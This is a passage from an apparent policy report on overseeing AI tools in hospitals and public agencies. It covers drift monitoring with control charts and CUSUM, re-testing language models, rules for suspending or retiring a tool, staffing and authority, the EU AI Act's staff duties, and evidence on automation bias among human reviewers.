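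Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, needs its own check because the AUC measures only how well the tool ranks patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, its AUC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But its average daily error in forecasting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, so a manager who monitored only the AUC would have been short of beds without knowing why.

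For each run, the log should record the time, inputs, score, version and threshold, whether anyone saw an alert, and what they did. The institution may need to keep the log for longer than the EU Act's six-month minimum, because a moderate fall in sensitivity can take more than six months to detect.

The log does not record which patients had sepsis. In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, 40 of the 8,860 unflagged patients had the complication, or about one in 220. A reviewer who read 100 of those records at random would probably find no cases. A more efficient method is to read the records of unflagged patients who received intravenous antibiotics, moved to intensive care or died. The hospital should use the same search criteria and the same definition of sepsis every month, because a change in either will look like drift.

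A tool's accuracy can't be measured until the outcomes it predicts are known. For a model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients within 30 days, that means waiting until next month to measure its accuracy for today's patients. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* therefore describes tracking "leading indicators", which show whether data and outputs look normal before outcomes are known. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a related check for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. A group of other models examines the same scan, and disagreement warns the radiologist that the tool may be wrong.

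An alarm should go to named people. According to IHI, a healthcare improvement organisation, some institutions assign each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* stresses that an alarm is not proof that performance has fallen, so they should check the data first, then the tool's version, the mix of patients and recent changes in practice. Someone on duty at any hour also needs the authority to turn the tool off without waiting for a committee. Users need to know that the tool is off and what to do meanwhile, and *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* recommends writing this into the model's operating procedure.

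### How long it takes to notice a decline

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit. The usual limit is three standard deviations from the expected value, which keeps chance alarms rare. Suppose a hospital has 20 true cases a month and expects 80% sensitivity. The lower limit is:

0.8 − 3 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.53

The chart raises an alarm only if the tool catches 10 or fewer of the month's 20 cases. If sensitivity falls to 70%, the chance of an alarm is about 5% in any month, and detection takes about 21 months on average. During that time the tool misses roughly 42 more patients than it would have at 80%. The chart would detect a fall to 50% much sooner, within two months on average.

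Setting the limit at two standard deviations speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Counting cases over a quarter reduces the effect of chance, although the hospital then gets only four results a year. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is usually better at detecting small, lasting declines because it adds up evidence from month to month.

To run one here, staff add each month's missed cases to a running total, subtract 5, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. Five is halfway between the four misses expected at 80% sensitivity and the six expected at 70%. Staff investigate when the total reaches 8. If the tool misses 7, 6, 8 and 7 cases in four successive months, a total that starts at zero rises to 2, 3, 6 and then 8, which sets off an alarm. The monthly chart would not have done so, because no single month had 10 misses.

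| Rule | Average time to detect a fall to 70% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, three standard deviations | 21 months | 32 years |
| Monthly, two standard deviations | 4 months | 2.6 years |
| Quarterly, two standard deviations | 7 months | 11 years |
| CUSUM, alarm at 8 | 8 months | 35 years |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | 5 months | 6 years |

These figures assume exactly 20 cases every month and a fall that begins at the start of a counting period. The CUSUM that triggers at 8 detects the fall in well under half the time the ordinary chart takes, with slightly fewer false alarms. The more sensitive version gives only one false alarm every six years on a single measure, but a hospital that tracks five measures on each of 20 tools would get about 17 a year, and someone has to investigate each one.

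*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing the fairness of clinical risk models, shows the same trade-off in 48 simulated runs. With the alarm threshold at four standard deviations, it detected 41 of the 48 shifts and raised 59 false alarms. Raising the threshold to eight reduced false alarms to 11, but the method detected 38 shifts and its median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

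*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. If any of four measures drops below its target, the tool raises an alert, which triggers retraining. The researchers set the targets at about the level the tool had recently achieved, with no allowance for chance, so ordinary variation could trigger a lot of retraining.

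Input checks can be much faster because they don't depend on true cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that collects 100 CT images a day. In the second month, the share of images the tool was not meant for rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. A CUSUM chart flagged the change after two days. An ordinary chart flagged it on day 34, but most later days fell just inside its limits, so staff might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke.

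A change in a tool's inputs may be harmless, and a tool can get worse while its inputs look normal. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore argue for separate statistical tests for changes in data and declines in performance. A hospital with only 20 cases a month can reasonably use input checks as an early warning and confirmed cases to decide what to do.

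None of these charts can detect much in small groups of patients. If a tenth of the 20 monthly cases come from one ethnic group, the hospital sees two such cases a month. In *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026) use the term fairness drift for performance that changes unequally between groups. To detect it, a hospital would usually have to combine a year or more of cases or pool results with other hospitals.

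### Re-testing language models

An institution that uses a language model should keep a fixed set of its own test cases. Before it accepts a new model version or an edited prompt, it should run both the old and new versions on these cases. It should also run them at regular intervals, because the supplier may not announce an update even when the contract requires it.

Reviewers should look at every case on which the two versions differ, since a better average can hide new errors, as it did in the Norwegian breast-screening comparison. Even if a new version makes no serious errors in 300 cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. For an agency that summarises 50,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 seriously wrong summaries. When staff find an error in live use, they can add that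 case to the test set, but they should keep the original cases so they can still compare versions.

A fixed test set goes out of date as real cases change, so people also have to sample live output. For tools that draft notes from recorded consultations, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's draft. The order matters because an omission is hard to spot in a fluent draft. The article also recommends checking the consultations where an omission would do the most harm, such as first visits and those where a patient learns of a serious diagnosis.

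*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a serious problem that UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital group, found through human review in 2024 while introducing a note-drafting tool from the company Abridge. The old note template had automatically listed the diagnoses from each visit. The team left the list out to simplify the template, and the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. After the team restored the list and trained the staff, accuracy returned to 80%. A test of the AI model alone would have missed the problem because the fault was in the template.

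UW Health also ran an automated test every two weeks for drift in time spent on notes, work outside normal hours and use of the tool. All three measures got worse around the time of the template problem, but every confidence interval included zero, so the changes could have been due to chance. People who read 797 visit records found the fault. This is one case, and the automated test did not measure coding accuracy, but it is a good reason not to rely on a dashboard of usage figures.

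Reviewing records by hand takes a lot of time. Professional coders at UW Health spent 598 hours on it, so the team built an automated reviewer with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, but on the ten most common diagnoses it found on average only 66% of the codes that the coders had assigned. The correlation can be high despite these omissions because it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. An institution that used the automated reviewer as the sole judge would miss many individual errors while the overall scores looked fine.

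A judge model may also miss the same errors as the model it checks, particularly if both come from the same developer. If the judge's vendor updates it, scores can change even when the product has not. The institution can sensibly use the judge to flag suspicious outputs for people to read, provided they also read a random sample of those it passed. It should keep the judge on a fixed version and re-test it against human reviewers before changing that version.

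### What monitoring has found and what it costs

Cook and colleagues report on 17 algorithms that Mayo built itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Now the team receives automatic emails about technical failures and weekly charts that show unusual counts. One chart showed a surge in use of a body-composition tool, which the team traced to a new user clicking on the wrong results. The team then clarified the instructions and improved its training materials.

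Some patterns emerged only in the yearly reviews. A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure looked different to the staff reporting it. The 2024 review showed that most failures involved large images or thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the tool's outline and 19 minutes with it. The tool could also run for over an hour on a large image before failing. The team stopped sending it such images and began work on a new model.

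Mayo had the source code, its own engineers and control of the routing. A hospital that buys its tools could copy the run counts and yearly reviews, but might have to wait for the vendor to fix any problems they reveal. Even a hospital that builds its own tools can monitor their use without re-testing their accuracy. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) tracked adoption and patterns of use of Scout, a language-model tool at Duke that searches patient records, but did not re-evaluate how well the tool performed its tasks.

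Nobody has a good general estimate of the cost of monitoring. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, found plenty of evidence about who does the work but little about what it costs. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of medical AI, of which 57% reported operating costs. They also describe interviews with 21 experts, which showed that monitoring was fragmented and undervalued, with no clear owner. This may help explain why only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their tools after implementation in 2024 (*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*).

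Evidence that monitoring protects patients is also limited, and El Arab and colleagues found little standardisation of methods, alarm thresholds or responses. The cases at Mayo and UW Health show that monitoring can find faults that staff would otherwise have encountered one at a time or not at all, but they don't show how many faults it missed.

### When to restrict, suspend or retire a tool

An institution should decide before launch what would make it stop using a tool, because afterwards the staff who depend on it will find reasons to wait. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, recommend setting rules in advance for alerts, stopping, recalibration, re-testing and rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. *High Time for Pathology AI* separates a warning threshold from a stop threshold and recommends re-testing, where the change warrants it, before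 the tool goes back into use. Wang and Wang add grounds that have nothing to do with accuracy, such as low use. Put together, the criteria might look like this:

| Decision | Grounds | Condition for full use |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Poor results in one patient group, ward or type of case | A local test shows that the fault has gone |
| Suspend | Sensitivity below the stop threshold, faulty inputs, an untested version in live use, more alerts than staff can handle, or a serious incident awaiting review | Staff have found the cause and tested the repair, and a named official approves |
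| Retire | No repair by an agreed date, low use, another tool that does the same job, the end of vendor support, or upkeep that outweighs the benefit | A new approval, as for a new tool |

Nobody has validated numerical cut-offs for these decisions. The stop threshold should depend on how well staff manage without the tool. If a hospital sees 20 sepsis cases a month, an alarm with 70% sensitivity still catches 14. If doctors alone would recognise all 14 just as early, the hospital loses little by turning the alarm off. If they would recognise only 10 of them in time, turning it off could harm four patients a month, and it may be better to keep it running with extra checks while the vendor repairs it.

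How to fix a tool depends on what caused the problem. When a breast-screening system from Google ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the images differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Retraining can help when the cases themselves have changed. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that the AUC of a model left alone fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a model retrained weekly ended at 0.838 and monthly retraining did about as well. But retraining would not have fixed the renamed scans at Mayo, and buyers of finished products often can't retrain them.

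The University of Michigan's hospital suspended its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts, and a later count showed that the number had risen. The hospital acted before anyone had measured the sepsis model's accuracy, which was reasonable because the volume of alerts was itself a problem.

Organisations may also retire a tool for reasons other than a safety fault. Mayo retired a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy after a change in Mayo's technical systems stopped images from reaching it. The team could perhaps have rebuilt the connection, but an alternative model was already in use. Wang and Wang describe a hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an information chatbot in December 2023. Departments had to keep its content up to date on top of their other work, and the hospital paid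 for licences, secure hosting and support. Few people used the chatbot, and other systems did some of the same things. After a cost-benefit review, the team that ran it recommended closing it. Management agreed, and the hospital shut it down in February 2025.

Withdrawing a tool also takes work. Staff have to export data, keep legally required records, disconnect other software and return to an older routine that newer colleagues may never have learned. Wang and Wang recommend using the contract and pilot plan to assign these jobs and set aside money for the transition, while the buyer can still ask the vendor to help.

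## The staff an institution needs

Classifying tools, negotiating contracts, running tests and responding to alarms require at least six kinds of knowledge, and few institutions can afford a specialist in each. An institution can still work out which kinds it lacks, because without each one it tends to miss a particular type of failure.

| Knowledge | Tasks that need it | Failure that goes unnoticed without it |
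|---|---|---|
| The decision itself | Choosing the outcome and threshold, judging errors | The tool predicts the wrong thing accurately, such as which claims investigators checked |
| Statistics and evaluation | Designing tests, reading vendors' figures | A good result comes from chance or from cases the model has already seen |
| Software and data engineering | Connecting data, logging versions | The tool runs on late, missing or wrongly formatted inputs |
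| Human factors (how people work with equipment) and safety | Designing alerts and fallback routines | Alerts reach people who cannot act on them or no longer read them |
| Procurement and law | Contracts, appeals, records | The institution has no right to the logs it needs after an incident |
| Ethics | Deciding whether a use is acceptable and who bears its errors | The tool works as intended and treats people unfairly |

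Some failures take two kinds of knowledge to find. A statistician might not guess that Epic's first sepsis model was relying on what doctors already suspected, and a doctor who did guess might not know how to test for it, so they need to go through the results together. A committee that only receives the statistician's finished report will probably miss the problem.

Ethics is the easiest of the six to drop, because a tool can work without it. An agency might, for example, run a fraud tool only on housing benefit because those records are the easiest to link. The tool could be accurate, lawful and properly installed, so the statistician, the lawyer and the engineer would have no problems to report. The agency would still need someone to ask whether it is fair to investigate only tenants when other claimants commit fraud too.

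Where the experts sit also matters. Hospitals have traditionally let each department buy its own technology because surgeons, for example, know best what surgery needs. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American surgeons' society, warns that when hospitals buy AI this way, nobody sees the risks across the whole hospital. It also calls for hospitals to examine the kinds of errors a tool makes as well as the number, because language models can be confidently wrong in ways that people rarely are. A central AI team can count errors but needs surgeons to identify the dangerous ones.

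The number of staff needed depends heavily on how many records someone has to read. At UW Health, professional coders needed about 45 minutes to review each visit. At that pace, a hospital that read 50 records a month for each of 20 tools would need 750 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs. Doing this for only its three most dangerous tools would take about 113 hours, less than one full-time job. Other reviews may go faster than checking diagnosis codes, but a hospital could easily run short of experienced reviewers before data scientists.

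### Roles and their powers

Expertise helps only if someone who has it can delay or stop a tool. In US federal agencies, the chief AI officer can overturn a decision that a use of AI is not high-impact, and can waive a safeguard. The Office of Management and Budget also expects the officer to promote AI, so the person who can stop a tool may also be the one who championed it. The job also involves a lot of paperwork. In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups.

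In England, two health IT safety standards require a more specialised role, the clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Under the 2018 versions, the officer must be a registered clinician with suitable experience and knowledge of risk management. The officer makes sure that the organisation identifies hazards, records them in a log and explains in a written safety case why the remaining risks are acceptable. Because both standards require an officer, the hospital's officer can question a counterpart at the vendor. A hospital that wants its officer to be able to block a launch should write that power into its procedures.

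Clinicians trained in informatics, the study of how health care uses data and software, can often translate between clinical staff and engineers. US physicians have been able to certify in the field since 2013, usually after a two-year fellowship. Many then become chief medical information officers, whose authority varies by hospital. The leaders of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which test AI for finding targets, had a similar mix of operational and technical skills.

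The US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) spreads the work more widely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes how the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out with staff they find themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was to designate or hire leads for responsible AI, the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. A service could designate a lead by adding the title to the job of an officer who is already busy.

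### Vacancies at the Defense Department

A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible-AI posts at the CDAO, one of them for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. With three of the team's ten posts filled, that is 126 uses per person, compared with about 38 if all ten were filled. These ratios overstate the team's workload because it mainly supports other parts of the department, but three people can't give much help with difficult cases.

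In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The vacancies may have contributed, but this is uncertain because the plan gave many of the tasks to other offices. GAO has clearer evidence about the council that coordinates the work, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out what others were doing while it built its own governance structure. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop again.

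GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. A Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Ten selected cases cannot represent the whole department, but a competent lead should be able to say who will monitor a system.

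GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the team's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, and GAO has set no completion date. The agreement may not lead to hiring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the department could not fully identify who did AI work or which posts needed AI skills. According to FEDweek, nobody was responsible for marking AI jobs in the personnel databases or developing a qualification programme. Earlier GAO recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

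The CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, as Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office move much more quickly. He may well be right about delivery, but speed is not a good measure of a team that is supposed to test and monitor. The responsible-AI team has orders both to assess rigorously and to remove policy barriers to adoption. When the two conflict, its three people will find it hard to insist on the assessment under leaders who prize speed.

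### Departures and hiring in the US government

The vacancies came during a much larger cut. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to cut its civilian staff by 5–8%, according to DefenseScoop (2026). He also froze hiring. The department employed more than 793,000 civilians that January. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the department had eliminated about 78,000 posts, or 10%, by the end of the year.

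Many people left through the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees resign but keep full pay until the end of September 2025. MeriTalk reports that the department approved about 53,200 applications and hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. Officials told GAO they had seen some benefits, such as a better-organised department, but that capacity was strained. GAO found no plan to review the effects of the cuts.

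These figures cover every kind of civilian employee, and the department can't say how many were AI specialists, partly because it never finished identifying them. But a voluntary scheme is a risky way to shrink a technical workforce, because the employer doesn't choose who goes and people with skills that companies want can leave most easily.

Recruitment across the government changed direction too. GAO checked 13 AI management and talent requirements from a 2023 executive order, including one to set up a talent task force, and found that agencies had met them all by June 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of designers and engineers who helped other agencies buy and build software. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring in about 1,000 technologists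 for two-year terms.

The Tech Force could fill gaps quickly, but its two-year terms are short for this work. Someone who joins when an agency starts choosing a tool may leave soon after the tool's first yearly review. The scheme's partners include Microsoft and Palantir, which sell to the government, and managers from partner companies can serve while on leave. An agency should not ask these managers to test their employer's product or a rival's.

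Agencies that complete their paperwork can still struggle to find people. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, listed hiring and developing AI staff among its difficulties, according to GAO.

### Recruit, retrain, share or contract

There is little direct evidence on which way of getting expertise works best, so the comparison below rests mostly on how each arrangement operates.

| Option | Speed | Main cost | Keeping the skill | Independence from vendors |
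|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit specialists | Slow, if anyone suitable applies | Permanent salaries at market rates | Hard where companies pay more | Good |
| Retrain existing staff | Months for the basics, years for real expertise | Time away from ordinary work | Probably easier, since they already have a career there | Good, unless the vendor runs the course |
| Share experts with other institutions | Fast once the arrangement exists | Low for each member | One departure affects every member | Good if the members pay |
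| Hire contractors | Often weeks | High daily rates | Knowledge leaves when the contract ends | Depends on the firm's other clients |

Recruiting gives an institution the most control, but funding a post doesn't guarantee filling it, as the Defense Department's seven empty posts show. Retraining existing staff suits jobs that depend on understanding the decision being made. A sepsis nurse can learn to read a control chart in a few days, whereas a statistician would need years on a ward to learn what the nurse knows. But a few days of training isn't enough to teach someone to design a trial.

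Small institutions should usually share statisticians and engineers. Shared staff may be one reason why hospitals in larger groups test more of their models. Hospitals that build their own models also test more, probably because they already employ people who can do the testing. 18F shared its staff with other agencies and charged for their time. When it closed, every agency that relied on the team lost it at once, which is a weakness of sharing.

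Contractors are useful for a defined job, such as connecting a tool to the records system. They are a poor choice for judging whether to keep the tool if their firm earns money from installing it. The institution should ask about such ties before signing, and it needs at least one employee who can tell whether the contractor's report is any good.

A small hospital could therefore manage with a modest permanent team: a clinician with a fixed day each week for AI and written authority to suspend a tool, an IT engineer who knows the data feeds, and a purchasing officer who knows which contract clauses to ask for. It could share a statistician with neighbouring hospitals and bring in legal and ethical advice when a new use needs it. Without the fixed day, the clinician will do the AI work after clinical hours and eventually stop doing it.

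### What the EU requires of staff

The EU AI Act sets a general duty covering staff who work with AI and a stricter one covering the people who oversee high-risk systems. The general duty applies to all deployers, including those whose systems are not high-risk. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

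This duty became much weaker in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where the AI is used and the people it affects.

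The European Parliament and Council said they made the change because strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and especially burdened small firms. That reasoning is fair for a bakery with a chatbot but less convincing for a hospital, which now has the same light duty. The old version was also never properly tested. It had applied since February 2025, but national authorities were due to start enforcing it only on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, and the new wording took effect a week before that.

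Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The July amendment kept this wording but postponed the duty, along with the other high-risk duties. Until it applies, an agency that assigns an untrained clerk to oversee a benefits-scoring tool does not breach Article 26, though it may break other laws.

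The article doesn't specify how to prove competence. A piece published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows only who has the job. Better evidence would be a person's results on test cases that include the tool's known errors. The deployer could also keep a record of training on the tool's current version, put the power to override or suspend the tool in writing, and draw up a rota that leaves time for review. US federal agencies already have to train and assess operators on the specific high-impact system they use, which is more demanding than the EU's literacy duty.

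The content of the training probably matters more than its length. According to National Law Review, the European Commission suggested in 2025 that a literacy programme cover what AI is, how it works, which AI the organisation uses and what its dangers are. This is a reasonable start for office staff, but a nurse who learns that AI can be biased still doesn't know what to do differently on the ward. If nurses at Tufts learned that the sepsis model often missed young adults, they would know to watch those patients more closely.

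Evidence that training changes behaviour is scarce, and some of the best comes from outside AI. In 2008 the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had not, although the training did not completely stop people from checking too little. This was a small laboratory study, and people may become less careful again after months of correct advice.

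Hospitals could make such practice a condition of using a tool. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend credentialing, in which a hospital formally checks that a clinician is qualified for a particular kind of work. They also think surgeons should tell patients how much training and experience they have with any AI involved in their care. Nobody has shown that credentialing for AI prevents harm, but a hospital could include a few wrong AI outputs in the practical test, see which clinicians catch them, and repeat the test after a major update to the tool.

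## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's errors

Hospitals, courts and benefits agencies often justify an opaque tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This is a safeguard only if that person can tell when the tool is wrong and do something about it. A benefits official who reads only the software's summary of a claim can't notice what the summary left out, so reviewers need information that did not come through the tool. Training gives them the skill to interpret that information, but they also need time to look at it and the authority to disagree, and they must not suffer for disagreeing. An official who has to write a page of reasons for every override, and nothing for agreeing, will agree more often.

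### What review does to the error rate

Suppose a tool errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. Then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, and pays staff to review every output. The reviewers correct 40% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct outputs. They fix 200 of the 500 wrong outputs but spoil 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. The review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions by only ten, from 500 to 490, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.9%.

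Review reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. At a 5% error rate, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The threshold is 4 times at a 20% error rate and 99 times at 1%. If the vendor improves the tool until it errs in 1% of cases, and *c* and *f* stay the same, review will raise the error rate from 1% to 2.6%.

The formula counts every mistake equally, although some do far more harm than others. It also assumes that reviewers see every case. A nurse who checks only the patients the sepsis alarm flags has no chance to catch the 40 patients in 10,000 whom it missed.

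### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. Errors of commission are easier to study because an experimenter can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

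Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

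A larger early experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations would help. In it, 457 American clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of the biased model's output, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

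Language models have the same effect on physicians, even those trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. If the scores average all six cases, the gap on the three altered ones was presumably about twice as large. The course was not enough to prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show how much it helped because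 there was no untrained group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

The worst laboratory figures probably exaggerate automation bias in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few studies that found the bias in such conditions found a much weaker effect. The size of the effect also varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public,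 put automation bias below 10% in both groups. But experimenters usually make the advice wrong in a third or a half of cases, and a reviewer whose tool errs one time in twenty has far less reason to become suspicious.

Reviewers may still miss a tool's errors after seeing evidence of them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classed as either very or barely responsive to a medicine. All the patients responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes.

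### When people and tools do better together

Physicians can also lose much of the benefit of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians were given up to six written cases, and half of the physicians could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, and so roughly 14 points above the physicians who used it.

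Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's and comment on both. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on who went first, the clinician or the AI. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI. Better design therefore recovered most of what the physicians in the earlier trial had lost, but the clinicians still added nothing measurable to the model's performance. The AI's advice also made some answers worse. Among clinicians who answered before seeing it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

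The best evidence that a person and a tool together can outperform either alone comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) is a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one US county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care. They looked at it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

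The teams did not simply send investigators to the children with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's history, and the teams' notes suggest that this left them more time to think about what was new in the latest report. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills could not, for legal and practical reasons, include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than the score alone, though this is less certain than the fall in injuries.

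The social workers had something to add because they knew about the new allegation, which was not in the algorithm's data. In the diagnosis trials, the physician and the model were given the same page of text, so it is not obvious what the physician was supposed to add. Before an institution counts a reviewer as a safeguard, it should therefore ask what information the reviewer has that the tool lacks.

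Expertise may sometimes be enough to catch the errors, though. In a trial of a language model called AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and cardiologists made fewer errors overall with the model than without it, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The trial did not test the model without a cardiologist.

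### Green's case against relying on oversight

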